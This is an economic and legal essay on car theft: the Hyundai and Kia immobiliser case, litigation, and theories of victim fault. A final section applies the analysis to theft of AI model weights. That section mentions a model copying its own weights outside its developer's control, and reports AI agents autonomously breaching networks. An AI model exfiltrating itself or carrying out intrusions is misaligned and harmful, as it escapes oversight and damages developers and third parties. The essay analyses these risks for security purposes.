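The 2015 figures come from *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a non-profit that collects American insurers' claims. The others come from *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024), in which HLDI's sister organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, summarises earlier HLDI research. By 2023 all Hyundai and Kia models had immobilisers, but the companies had already sold about 9 million cars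 without them. In *Hyundai and Kia on the hook for $500 million-plus*, Dura (2025) reports that, according to Minnesota's attorney general, the companies did fit immobilisers to cars sold in Canada and Mexico.

### How the thefts spread

For years the omission seemed to do little harm. In 2019, insurers received about as many theft claims for Hyundais and Kias as for the average car. Then, in late 2020, teenagers known as the "Kia Boyz" began posting videos that showed how to steal the cars, according to the law firm Dechert. By the second half of 2023, there were 11.7 theft claims a year for every 1,000 Hyundais and Kias. That was more than 11 times the rate in the first half of 2020 and more than eight times the rate for other makes. (These claims include thefts of parts and belongings as well as of whole cars.)

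Minnesota had one of the worst outbreaks. Thieves took 384 Hyundais and Kias in Minneapolis and Saint Paul in 2021 and 3,293 in 2022, according to a press release from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025). The thefts also harmed people other than the owners. The office links the 2022 thefts in Minneapolis alone to five homicides, 13 shootings, 36 robberies and 265 crashes, or at least one crash for every 13 cars stolen in the two cities.

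In the simple model of the European mandate, a car without an immobiliser faces 2.7 times its original risk of theft once 90% of cars have one. The risk for Hyundais and Kias rose far more. In the model, thieves try cars at random, but anyone can recognize a Kia by its badge. The videos probably also created new thieves, by showing people how to steal a car when they would never have worked it out themselves.

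The number of cars sharing the same weakness also matters. Suppose a thief values the time and effort of learning to defeat a lock at *F*, and each car he then steals brings him a net gain of *g*. Learning is worthwhile only if he expects to steal more than *F*/*g* cars with that lock. A lock found on millions of cars almost certainly meets that condition, though one found on a few hundred may not. The videos then reduced *F* to a few minutes' viewing. An owner's risk therefore depended more on how many other people had bought the same kind of car than on anything she did.

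Owners of other makes may even have gained. Hyundais and Kias rose from 5.0% of vehicles stolen in Saint Paul in 2021 to 30.5% in 2022, while the number stolen rose by 611%. For every 1,000 vehicles stolen there in 2021, these figures imply the following:

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundais and Kias | 50 | 356 |
| Other makes | 950 | 810 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,166 |

If diversion explains the whole fall in thefts of other makes, nearly half of the extra thefts of Hyundais and Kias would otherwise have been from owners of those other makes. Data from one city in one year are weak support for that assumption. But total thefts also rose by about 17%, so the videos probably did more than change which cars thieves took.

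### What the software upgrade did

In February 2023 Hyundai and Kia began offering owners a free software upgrade that stops the engine from starting unless the key is in the ignition. They gave the Highway Loss Data Institute the identification number of every eligible car and the date of any upgrade. The institute matched these records to insurance claims and compared upgraded cars with the rest, adjusting for factors including model, model year, state, registered vehicles per square mile, the driver's age and sex, and calendar month.

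| Claims for upgraded cars, compared with the rest | Study to December 2023 | Study to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All theft | −53% | −46% |
| Theft of the whole car | −64% | −52% |
| Vandalism | +61% | +50% |

Owners chose whether to get the upgrade, so the comparison isn't an experiment. Careful owners may have been more likely to get it, which would exaggerate its effect. But owners in areas with more theft had more reason to get it, which would hide some of the effect. Hyundai owners were most likely to get it in Minnesota and the District of Columbia, where theft was well above average.

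The rise in vandalism probably reflects failed thefts. Upgraded cars carry a window sticker to warn thieves off, but many thieves seem not to have noticed or believed it. For them the upgrade was a hidden precaution, which they discovered only after breaking a window or damaging the steering column. Owners were still better off, because vandalism costs them much less than losing a car.

Upgraded cars remained easy targets partly because the software blocks the ignition only if the driver locks the car with the remote fob, and many drivers use the switch on the door instead. The states that investigated the companies also alleged that thieves could, and often did, get around the software. Dura mentions a man whose car was stolen nine times, seven of them after an earlier software fix. About a fifth of the affected cars couldn't take the upgrade.

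The second study also shows that theft fell sharply among cars without the upgrade. By December 2024, theft claims for eligible Hyundais were 71% below their mid-2023 peak. But only 41% of those cars had the upgrade, and a 46% reduction for 41% of cars lowers the average by 19%. The month-by-month estimates in the Highway Loss Data Institute's model for Hyundai imply that claims fell by 62% between July 2023 and December 2024 among otherwise similar cars whose upgrade status hadn't changed.

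One possible reason for the fall is that thieves met enough upgraded cars to give up on Hyundais and Kias in general, as thieves seem to have done with American cars when a few had LoJack. Another is that teenagers lost interest in stealing them. The first explanation would make the upgrade worth much more than the table suggests, while the second would mean the fall was mostly luck. The published studies can't distinguish between the two, but comparing theft trends between states might, because the share of insured, eligible Hyundais with the upgrade ranged from 42% to 73%.

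### Who could have prevented the thefts most cheaply

The carmaker is the obvious candidate to prevent these thefts. An immobiliser cost no more than €50 in a Dutch car in the 1990s. According to Insurance Journal (2023), insurers say they owe American drivers more than $1 billion for these thefts, and they count 14.3 million affected cars. That is at least $70 a car, excluding uninsured losses, crashes and police time. A factory-fitted immobiliser also works no matter how the owner locks the door.

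Owners could do much less. They could use a steering-wheel lock, which the companies gave away, or get the upgrade and remember to use the fob. But almost two years after the free upgrade became available, about 60% of eligible cars in the institute's data still didn't have it. (The companies gave a higher figure for uptake, and the data may include scrapped cars.)

Even if the law had fined owners who failed to get the upgrade, and all of them had obeyed, the eligible cars would still have had about 20 theft claims a year per 1,000 at the peak. That is 46% below the actual rate of about 37, but cars of all makes had fewer than three. Blaming owners achieves little when the maker controls the lock. Buyers could have protected themselves well only by choosing a different car, and most drivers don't know whether their car has an immobiliser.

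Insurers can see which models thieves prefer and charge more to cover them. That gives the next buyer a reason to choose another model and the maker a reason to improve the car, but it comes too late for people who already own one. A video platform could have removed the first videos showing how to steal the cars at little expense, but it would have had to find them before viewers copied them, and the cars would still have been easy to steal when somebody else worked out the method. Police had to deal with thieves one at a time, and few teenagers can pay for a car they have wrecked.

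### Suing the maker for a thief's crime

Owners sued first, filing a class action in August 2022. The settlement pays between $80 million and $145 million for out-of-pocket losses, according to CBT News, and includes the software upgrade. The companies did not admit liability. A federal appeals court upheld the settlement in January 2026 despite two objectors (Clough, 2026, *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement*). One of them petitioned the Supreme Court, which returned his petition as defective in October and gave him 60 days to correct it, according to *Hyundai / Kia Car Theft Defect Class-Action Lawsuit* (Hagens Berman, 2022), a page that the owners' lawyers keep up to date.

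Seventeen cities and towns in seven states also sued to recover what the thefts had cost them. In their motion to dismiss, Kia and Hyundai argued that they had no duty to protect local governments from the cost of other people's crimes, and that such a duty would expose them to unlimited liability.

In *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected the first argument under Wisconsin and Ohio law. In Wisconsin, everyone owes others ordinary care against foreseeable harm, and the cities had plausibly alleged that the harm was foreseeable. Ohio's highest court had already let Cincinnati sue gun makers over how they designed and distributed their guns. The judges saw this as a duty to take care in one's own business, not a duty to control criminals, so the thief's crime did not excuse the carmaker. They were deciding only whether the claims could go ahead,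 so they assumed that the cities' allegations were true.

New York law generally imposes no duty to prevent crimes by third parties, so the judges asked the state's highest court whether the carmakers owed such a duty to its cities. The New York Court of Appeals accepted the question in *City of Buffalo v Hyundai Motor Am., Inc* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that had backed the companies, lists the case as settled on April 3, 2026, apparently before the court answered.

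The economic case for holding the maker liable is that the thief can't pay. If his crime cancels the maker's responsibility, the party best able to prevent the theft bears none of its cost. For this purpose, it matters little who receives the money. The companies argued that insurers shouldn't recover their payouts, because the insurers had collected premiums to cover theft. A trial judge disagreed in November 2023. In September 2026 the appeals court let about 200 insurers pursue the Korean parent companies as well (Santiago, 2026, *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents*). That ruling concerned whether American courts have jurisdiction over the parents, not whether they were at fault, and it left part of the jurisdiction question to the lower court.

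The makers' best argument is that American rules did not require immobilisers. Judge Bade, who dissented in the cities' case, explained that the federal standard on theft protection accepts an immobiliser but leaves the choice of device to the maker. Regulators wrote it that way in 1968 to avoid discouraging new inventions. Bade concluded that state courts can't make carmakers pay for choosing something else. The majority declined to consider the question.

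A maker could also have decided from the theft figures before the videos that immobilisers weren't worth fitting. In early 2020, Hyundais and Kias had about one theft claim a year per 1,000 cars, or about 15 per 1,000 cars over the 14.5 years that a Dutch car lasts. If immobilisers at $55 each had prevented half of these claims, they would have cost about $7,600 per claim prevented, which is more than the $7,001 average loss from an American vehicle theft in 2015.

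But that calculation leaves out the risk that the method would spread. A single year at the 2023 rate brought more than ten extra claims per 1,000 cars, about as many as ten ordinary years would bring. Nearly all other carmakers had decided that immobilisers were worth fitting, and Hyundai and Kia had decided the same for neighboring markets. Fear of limitless liability also seems exaggerated if courts stick to negligence, because a maker then pays only if it left out a precaution that was worth its cost.

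### The settlement with the states

In December 2025, Hyundai and Kia settled with 35 attorneys general. They agreed to put immobilisers in all future cars sold in the United States and to offer a free metal sleeve that protects the ignition of every affected car, including those that already have the software. They will also pay the states $4.5 million to cover the investigation and up to $4.5 million to owners.

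Only owners who had the software upgrade, or an appointment to get it, can claim from the fund, and only for thefts or attempted thefts on or after April 29, 2025. The upgrade condition is a mild form of contributory fault, because an owner who ignored the free upgrade gets nothing. The fund is also small: Columbia Gorge News gives a limit of $4,500 for a car that is a total loss, so the money would run out after 1,000 such claims.

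Most of the cost is in the sleeves. The companies estimate that fitting them to every eligible car could cost more than $500 million, or about $55 a car, which is roughly what an immobiliser would have cost. They planned to notify owners in early 2026, and each owner has a year from the notice to have the work done, so the first offers should expire in early 2027. If owners take up the sleeves at the same rate as they had taken up the software by the end of 2024, the companies will spend about $200 million and more than half of the eligible cars will not get one.

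## Keys left in the car and the case for blaming careless owners

An immobiliser cannot stop a thief who finds the key in the parked car. Carmakers can do little about owners who leave it there, so these thefts are a better test of whether the law should blame owners than the Hyundai and Kia thefts were.

Suppose a car owner can cut her risk of theft from 5% a year to 2% by always taking her key with her, at a cost of $30 a year in time and trouble. Each theft costs $1,500, not counting the thief's gain. The owner bears $600 of this, her insurer another $600, and the police, the courts and anyone the thief runs into bear the remaining $300.

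| Per year | Leaves the key | Takes the key |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | $0 | $30 |
| Owner's expected loss | $30 | $12 |
| Total cost to the owner | $30 | $42 |
| Expected loss to everyone, including the owner | $75 | $30 |
| Total cost to society | $75 | $60 |

Taking the key is worth $45 a year to society but only $18 to the owner. The inconvenience costs her the equivalent of $30 a year, so she leaves the key in the car. To change her decision, the law has to make leaving the key at least $12 a year more expensive for her.

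The benefit of care is $45 only if a thief who finds no key gives up. If some thieves go on to find a key in another car, the benefit shrinks, and once a third of the prevented thefts are replaced by thefts of other cars, it no longer exceeds the $30 cost.

### A lighter sentence for stealing from the careless

The simplest solution is to fine owners whose cars are stolen with the key inside. A careless owner would then pay, on average, 5% of the fine each year, so any fine above $240 would make it cheaper to be careful.

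Two proposals go further and change the thief's punishment. Harel (1994), in *Efficiency and Fairness in Criminal Law*, argued that courts should excuse criminals whose victims were careless, or punish those criminals less. Ben-Shahar and Harel (1995), in *Blaming the Victim*, developed the economic argument, treating victims as a second source of law enforcement that can replace or reinforce the government's efforts. The two are hard to coordinate because victims usually have reason to do more or less than is best for society. Under their proposed rule, which they call contributory fault, a victim who takes less than optimal care loses some of the state's protection, because the court reduces the thief's sentence. Potential victims then take care in order to keep full protection.

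Suppose a joyrider values a car at $500. He has a 5% chance of conviction and would pay $12,000 to avoid the sentence, so his expected sanction is $600 and he leaves the car alone. If the court would cut the sentence by a third because the key was in the ignition, his expected sanction would fall to $400 and he would take the car. Enough thieves like him would push the risk of theft for cars with keys left in them above 7%. Leaving the key would then cost an owner more than $42 a year, so she would start taking it with her.

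The discount might have to be large. Getting from 5% to 7% means raising theft from careless owners by 40%. If a 1% cut in the sentence raises such theft by 1%, a discount of 29% is enough. If it raises theft by only 0.3%, the discount has to be about two thirds. Joyriders also have to know and care about the discount. Fisher (2014), in *Economic Analysis of Criminal Law*, notes that offenders may be too optimistic about their chances of escaping, and a shorter sentence won't much tempt a thief who doesn't expect to serve one.

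Ben-Shahar and Harel say that contributory fault doesn't sacrifice deterrence. This is true if every owner responds, because no thief then gets the discount and the theft rate falls to 2%. But each owner who stays careless faces a 7% risk instead of 5%, which costs society another $30 a year. Each owner who becomes careful saves society only $15. The discount therefore does more harm than good unless at least two thirds of careless owners become careful. A fine is much safer because an owner who ignores it pays $240 after a theft, but the fine doesn't encourage additional thefts.

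The discount's effect also depends on what the thief can see. He can see a key in the ignition through the window, but not a spare key in the glove box. If he takes cars without knowing which have a spare key inside, only the average sentence matters to him. If every owner were careful, the average would be the full sentence, and an owner who went back to keeping a spare in the glove box would attract no extra thieves. Some owners would do so, so the rule can't keep everyone careful.

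Adding to the sentence for stealing from careful owners wouldn't encourage theft, but in this example it can't give owners the same incentive to take care. Even if it made careful owners perfectly safe, they would spend $30 on care to avoid an expected loss of $30, so they would gain nothing.

### How hard to punish thieves when owners respond

Owners' care also affects what the penalty for theft in general should be. The usual rule sets a fine equal to the harm, scaled up for the chance that the offender escapes punishment. In 1992, Polinsky and Shavell added the cost of imposing the fine. Someone facing this fine commits the act only if he gains more than everyone else loses. Hylton (1996), in *Optimal Law Enforcement and Victim Precaution*, took victims' precautions into account and found that, for intentional offences, the best penalty is lower than the victim's harm plus the state's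 enforcement cost.

A simple calculation shows why this can happen. Let *H* be the harm to the owner and her insurer, *k* the cost of a theft to the public, and *S* the expected penalty. If *S* rises by a dollar, *D* fewer thefts happen at the existing level of care. Owners have less to fear, so they also spend *a* dollars less on care. Let *B* be what the last dollar of care is worth to society. The change in total cost is

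−*D*(*H* + *k* − *S*) + *a*(*B* − 1).

The first term is the saving from deterrence. The thieves who give up are those who found the theft barely worth the penalty, so each theft they don't commit saves other people *H* + *k* and costs the thief *S*. The second term is the net cost of owners taking less care. They save *a* dollars, but the care they no longer take was worth *aB* to society.

At the standard penalty, *S* = *H* + *k*, the first term is zero. If care is worth more to society than owners spend on it, *B* is above one and the second term is positive. Raising the penalty further would then cost society money, and lowering it slightly would save money. The total is lowest where

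*S* = *H* + *k* − *a*(*B* − 1)/*D*.

In the keys example, *H* + *k* is $1,500, and care is worth two and a half times as much to society as to the owner. If she could adjust her care gradually, she would spend until the last dollar saved her only a dollar, so *B* would be 2.5. Suppose that, for every 1,000 cars, each extra dollar of expected penalty deters a hundredth of a theft and reduces spending on care by $1. The best expected penalty is then $1,350. If thieves have a one-in-ten chance of conviction, the best actual penalty is $13,500 instead of $15,000.

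The weak point is the assumption that *B* is above one. If the people who still stole cars all gained more than $1,500 from each theft, stopping them would destroy value, and owners would be taking too much care. Something like this may be true of a factory that pays for its pollution and carries on. It is hard to believe of joyriders, who are more likely to carry on because they don't expect to face the penalty. That may be why the result is limited to intentional offences. (Anyone who thinks that thieves' gains shouldn't count at all would reject *H* + *k* as the starting point, because each deterred theft would then save the full $1,500 however high the penalty already was.)

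It isn't always bad for owners to relax their precautions. Fisher describes Richard Posner's view that victims' precautions are among the wastes that theft causes. On that view, a penalty that lets people stop worrying about their keys does some good.

Curry (2014), in *Malice Aforethought*, offers a way to decide between these views. In Curry's model, some thieves come across an opportunity, such as an unlocked bicycle, and take it. Others set out to steal and search until they find a target, such as an unlocked car. Precautions prevent opportunistic thefts but only shift planned thefts to other victims. Harsher penalties make owners less careful in both cases. For opportunistic theft, this offsets some of the deterrence, while for planned theft it saves money spent on precautions that only shifted the theft. Curry concludes that planned thefts should carry heavier penalties, though the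 difference should be smaller when the same precaution guards against both kinds.

Someone who happens to notice a key and drives away would therefore get a lighter sentence than someone who planned the theft. This resembles Ben-Shahar and Harel's discount, but the court would look at what the thief did and wouldn't have to judge the owner. The two rules differ over a thief who tours car parks looking for keys. He would get the discount under contributory fault, because the owner was just as careless, but the heavier sentence under Curry's reasoning. The heavier sentence seems right, because if one owner takes her key he will find another car with a key in it.

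### Tickets, lawsuits and insurance

Existing law mostly puts pressure on careless owners without changing the thief's sentence. Many American states and cities make it an offence to leave a car unattended with the engine running or the key in the ignition. The driver can get a ticket whether or not anyone steals the car, so the police don't have to reconstruct what she did before a theft. The fine can also be small, since $60 is enough to make care worthwhile for a habitually careless driver who expects a ticket every five years. But the rule does little if officers rarely look into parked cars.

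Violating one of these traffic rules can also make the owner liable for what the thief does next. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver left a truck in a public alley in Washington, D.C., with the key in it, and a thief drove it away and ran someone over. The federal appeals court held the truck's owner liable because the driver had broken a local ordinance. An Illinois court took the same view of a taxi company in *Ney v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1952). But courts in Indiana, Massachusetts and Minnesota refused to hold owners liable on similar facts, even though those states had comparable rules. They reasoned that the theft and the thief's bad driving were new causes that ended the owner's responsibility. Hyundai and Kia later made much the same argument against the American cities that sued them.

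A modest amount of liability would change an owner's behavior. If one stolen car in 13 crashes, as in the Minnesota outbreak, an owner with a 5% annual risk of theft has about a 0.4% chance each year of a thief crashing her car. If she had to pay average damages of about $3,100 per crash, her expected cost of carelessness would rise by the necessary $12 a year. Liability also compensates the people the thief hits, who are unlikely to get anything from him. But if the owner's insurance pays the damages, she again has too little reason to take the key.

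A Canadian case considered whether even a thief can sue a careless owner. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Extra extra garage owes duty of care to intoxicated minors* explains that an Ontario court held that Rankin's Garage owed a duty of care to a minor who had helped steal one of its cars. The judges distinguished the garage from a homeowner who accidentally leaves the keys in an unlocked car. The garage had many vehicles, attracted joyriders and only had to lock the cars and put the keys away to secure them. The Supreme Court of Canada reversed the decision in 2018 because the evidence showed that the garage should have foreseen theft, but did not show that it should have foreseen injury.

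The distinction between garages and homeowners makes economic sense even though the garage won. A business with 50 cars could protect them all with one key cabinet. If the cabinet and the trouble of using it cost $500 a year, that is $10 per car, a third of what care costs the owner in the example.

Insurers can also refuse to pay if the owner left the key in the car, as many British policies allow. A careless owner would then bear the insurer's $600 share of the loss as well as her own, so carelessness would cost her $60 a year instead of $30, which is more than enough incentive to take the key. Raising her deductible for such thefts by a little over $240 would be less drastic and would give her the same incentive as the fine.

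| Rule | What would make care pay |
|---|---|
| Fine after a theft | More than $240 |
| Ticket for leaving the key | More than $60, if she expects one every five years |
| Liability for the thief's crash | Average damages above about $3,100 |
| Higher deductible | More than $240 extra |
| Lighter sentence for the thief | Enough extra theft to raise her risk above 7% |

In this example, the owner and the insurer could solve the problem themselves. Care saves them a combined $36 a year and costs $30, so an exclusion with a lower premium could leave both better off. The case for a public rule depends on how much of the loss falls on other people. If the insurer bore $300 and everyone else $600, care would be just as valuable to society, but it would save the owner and the insurer only $27, less than the $30 it costs, so they would have no reason to agree to an exclusion.

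The example also leaves out that people buy insurance partly to cover their own lapses. Under an exclusion, someone who leaves her key in the car once in ten years may lose the car's whole value. A higher deductible would cost her less than a refusal to pay.

### Careful people who pay for careless ones

Harel's case for what he calls comparative fault is partly about fairness. In an earlier version of the article (Harel 1993), he argues that careless people are more likely to become victims, so protecting them costs the state more. Careful people help pay for this, and Harel describes them as exploited.

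The amounts in the example are small. Even if all $300 of the public cost goes to police and courts, a careless owner costs taxpayers $15 a year and a careful one $6. If half of owners are careless and everyone pays the same tax, each careful owner overpays by $4.50. She overpays by another $9 if her insurer charges everyone the same premium. Most of the unfairness therefore comes from insurance, and a shorter sentence for the thief wouldn't remove it.

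Some such subsidies may also be fair. People in quiet villages help pay for policing in cities where thieves are more common, and few would want courts to go easier on city thieves for that reason. Harel would presumably reply, fairly, that living in a city isn't careless. But then the complaint rests on the owner's fault and not just on the cost of protecting her. A fine would address that complaint directly by making her pay for the extra protection she needs.

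Vera Bergelson, a law professor at Rutgers, reached a similar conclusion from a theory of rights. In *Conditional Rights and Comparative Wrongs* (2005), she argues that people's rights depend partly on their own actions. Victims can reduce their right not to be harmed, either voluntarily, by consenting or accepting a risk, or involuntarily, by attacking someone else's rights. She argues that the defendant should then have a complete or partial defence. In a later book, quoted by ABA Journal's *Law Prof*, she writes that considerations of "fairness and effectiveness" require criminal law to take victims into account.

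Bergelson's theory supports a discount for car thieves less than Harel's does. An owner who leaves her key in the ignition hasn't attacked anyone or agreed to let a stranger drive away. At most she has accepted a risk, and if she forgot the key, it is hard to argue that she accepted even that. The theory fits better when the victim started a fight or agreed to take part in something dangerous.

In *Blaming the Victim* (2005), a reply to Bergelson, Heidi Hurd rejected a general defence of this kind. She argued that a victim's imprudence doesn't lessen the offender's wrong. The joyrider knows that the car belongs to someone else, whether or not the key is in it. If his sentence should reflect the wrong he did, the owner's foolishness is no reason to reduce it.

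There may be a small reason to punish a thief who found the keys in the car less than one who broke in, because he didn't smash a window or force a lock. But he would deserve the same leniency if the owner had dropped her key through no fault of her own, so it doesn't depend on her carelessness.

Hurd's objection is strong against the discount but doesn't apply to the fine. An owner can owe something for the risk she imposes on the police and other road users while the thief remains fully responsible for stealing. Quillette's *A Modest Defense of Victim Blaming* (2023), an opinion article, argues against the idea that blaming a victim must reduce the offender's blame. Civil courts do divide responsibility that way when an accident victim was careless, because they have one sum of money to divide, but a court can fine an owner without shortening the thief's prison sentence.

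Even in civil law, comparing the two parties may mislead. Simons (2024), in *Victim Fault and Victim Strict Responsibility in Anglo-American Tort Law*, argues that courts usually shouldn't hold victims and injurers to the same standard of care. An owner who leaves her key in the car mainly risks her own property, while a careless driver mainly risks other people. That difference shrinks if a thief is likely to crash the car, so the crash figures matter for fairness as well as deterrence.

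### Proof, reporting and hardship

Fining owners whose cars are stolen after they leave the key inside gives them a reason not to report the theft. Suppose an uninsured car is worth $400 and the police have an even chance of recovering it undamaged. Reporting the theft is worth $200 to the owner, so she won't report it if she faces a $240 fine. The police then lose a report that might have helped them catch the thief. An insured owner usually has to report the theft before she can claim, but the fine gives her a reason to lie about where she left the key.

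The court may have trouble finding out whether that is true. An undamaged ignition used to be good evidence that the thief had a key, but thieves can now reprogram a car's electronics, so it may only show that he had the right equipment. Suppose courts fail to identify 40% of careless owners and wrongly blame 10% of careful ones. A careless owner then has a 3% chance of a fine each year and a careful one a 0.2% chance, so the fine has to exceed about $430 instead of $240, and some people who took their keys will have to pay it.

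These mistakes matter more if the thief's sentence depends on them. His lawyer will try to show that the owner was careless, and she may have to defend her habits in court. Gruber (2004), in *Righting Victim Wrongs*, is less worried about this because she thinks criminal trials already treat victims as blameless and truthful when some are neither. But an owner who expects hostile questions may decide not to report the theft, even though a lighter sentence for the thief would not add to her loss once the car is gone.

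A discount would also give officials more discretion. Hylton (2018), in *Whom Should We Punish, and How?*, warns that wide discretion and heavy penalties make it easier for law enforcers to demand bribes. If a note that the key was in the ignition takes a third off a thief's sentence, the officer who writes the report could demand a bribe to include it.

A graded discount fits awkwardly with the way criminal law treats other excuses. Katz (2003), in *Harm and Justification in Negligence*, describes a driver who speeds through a crowded market to get an injured passenger to hospital and kills several people. If the passenger's injury was almost serious enough to justify the risk, the driver gets hardly any credit. Katz connects this with a general refusal in criminal law to recognize partial defences. Judges consider many circumstances at sentencing, so a discount is possible. But thieves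 and owners could act on it only if it were fairly predictable, and a judge's general impression of the case isn't predictable enough.

The hardest cases are owners whom a court would consider careless but for whom care is expensive. A courier who stops 100 times a day might lose $150 worth of time a year by switching off the engine and taking the key at every stop. Since that would save society only $45, she shouldn't do it. A driver whose key is stuck in a broken ignition might need a $300 repair that she can't afford. The repair may well be worthwhile over the life of the car, but a fine won't help her pay for it.

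Harel would use comparative fault only selectively, and Ben-Shahar and Harel would reduce protection only when a victim falls short of the optimal level of care. In principle, that spares the courier, but a court would have to know how burdensome care is for her, and it is much easier to ask whether the key was in the van. If the court gets her case wrong, a $240 fine costs her $12 a year on average, and the public receives the money. A sentence discount for the thief that raises her risk from 5% to 7% also costs her $12 a year, but nobody receives that money, and the extra thefts cost other people another $18.

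## Who gains when an AI developer protects its model weights

An AI developer deciding whether to guard its models faces much the same choice as a car owner deciding whether to keep up a $30 precaution, except that a theft could harm other people far more than it harms the developer. The property at risk is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model does its job well. A report by the research organisation RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's general design, which he may be able to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent for about 750 words.

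Unlike a car thief, someone who copies model weights leaves the owner with the original. The developer can keep selling access to its model and may not know about the theft. It has lost exclusivity, so the thief's gain and the developer's loss can be very different. An intelligence agency that uses a copy in secret may gain a lot without reducing the developer's sales. A hacker who posts the weights online may gain only a reputation but destroy most of the model's commercial value.

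### Who would want them

Ordinary criminals have limited use for stolen weights. Running a large model for paying customers takes a lot of specialised chips, and a thief who sold access openly would have to compete on price with the developer he had robbed. Stealing access to a model that someone else is running is easier, and criminals already do this on a large scale. Security researchers call it LLMjacking. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and up to $1 million in total at some organisations.

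States have better reasons to steal the weights themselves. A government could get a model that its own companies can't yet build, perhaps before the developer has released it, and the government's engineers could train away the safeguards against misuse. If the model is good at AI research, the government could also use it to catch up faster. Other possible thieves include a rival company, an employee with a grudge, and an activist who thinks powerful models should be public. The model itself could also be the thief, if it developed aims its developer didn't intend and copied its weights to computers outside the developer's control.

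RAND groups attackers by capability rather than motive and defines a security level for each group. It based the levels on interviews with about 30 experts.

| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
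| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, eight layers |

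Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. An economist would want to know how much each extra million dollars reduces the risk, but at SL4 and SL5 the experts' answers range from almost nothing to a great deal.

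### What thieves have taken so far

No developer of leading closed models appears to have publicly confirmed that outsiders stole its weights. RAND counts one definite case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, a Meta model in 2023, and arguably a second, a Mistral model in 2024. Both leaks seem to have come from someone with authorised access rather than from a break-in.

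This is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI have also shown that outsiders can get inside a leading developer. They used Anthropic's Claude to reach OpenAI's private code during security testing, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). They reached code rather than weights, but a developer presumably wants to keep both private.

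The closest thing to a confirmed theft happened in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs open models for more than 10,000 customers. On October 6 the company discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. David (2026) recounts in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the company at first reported no evidence of access to customers' models. On October 24 an intruder reached its development machines through a cloud provider that hosted them. On November 9 Fireworks said its investigation had found access to secrets, datasets and "incomplete model weights" in a limited set of accounts.

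Fireworks AI has confirmed that intruders reached some customers' model weights, but not that anyone left with a working model. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal, quotes the company as saying "incomplete models", while *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account, calls the weights "unfinished". The intruders may have reached parts of finished models, which could be useless on their own, or full copies of models still in training, which could be worth something. Since Fireworks's business is running open models, the weights were probably customers' own versions of models that anyone can download. The breaches are therefore poor evidence of a theft from a frontier developer, one of the few companies building the most capable models.

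The incidents at Uber, Cursor and Notion are evidence of how far the harm from one company's weak security can spread. All three companies traced their incidents to the AI vendor Fireworks, although David notes that nobody has confirmed that a single intrusion caused them. Uber says that an attacker used the vendor's credentials to read driver's license data, and Uber's drivers had no control over how carefully Fireworks guarded its passwords. A key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks gave access to further credentials, and Cursor ended up serving its users a tampered coding extension for about 11 hours. Notion reported that intruders had accessed chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of its workspaces (Arghire, 2026, *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*).

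### What changes when the loot is a model

Shavell's model of theft depends on what the thief gains, what he gives up to commit the theft, and what society loses. All three are different when the stolen property is an AI model's weights.

A stolen model goes out of date quickly. Chinese models have lagged behind the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, and anyone can download many of the best Chinese models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million with a stolen model would cost about $220,000 with a newer model seven months later.

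Suppose a stolen copy of a model's weights is worth $50 million a month to a thief until free models catch up, seven months after release. If he steals it on the day of release, he gains $350 million. If he needs another three months to get in, he gains $200 million, and after seven months he gains nothing. A precaution that delays him by three months therefore cuts his gain by 43%, even though he still gets all the weights.

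Stolen weights stay valuable longer if the developer hasn't released the model. A government may also want a lead of a few months, so delay probably discourages criminals more than states.

Breaking in is getting cheaper too. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. The result still suggests that skilled labor will soon be a small part of the price of breaking into a leading developer, though $168 is not an estimate of that price.

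In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out an intrusion from start to finish and reached some of the company's internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also describes how the company used AI to detect and analyse the intrusion, so the cost of defence may be falling as well.

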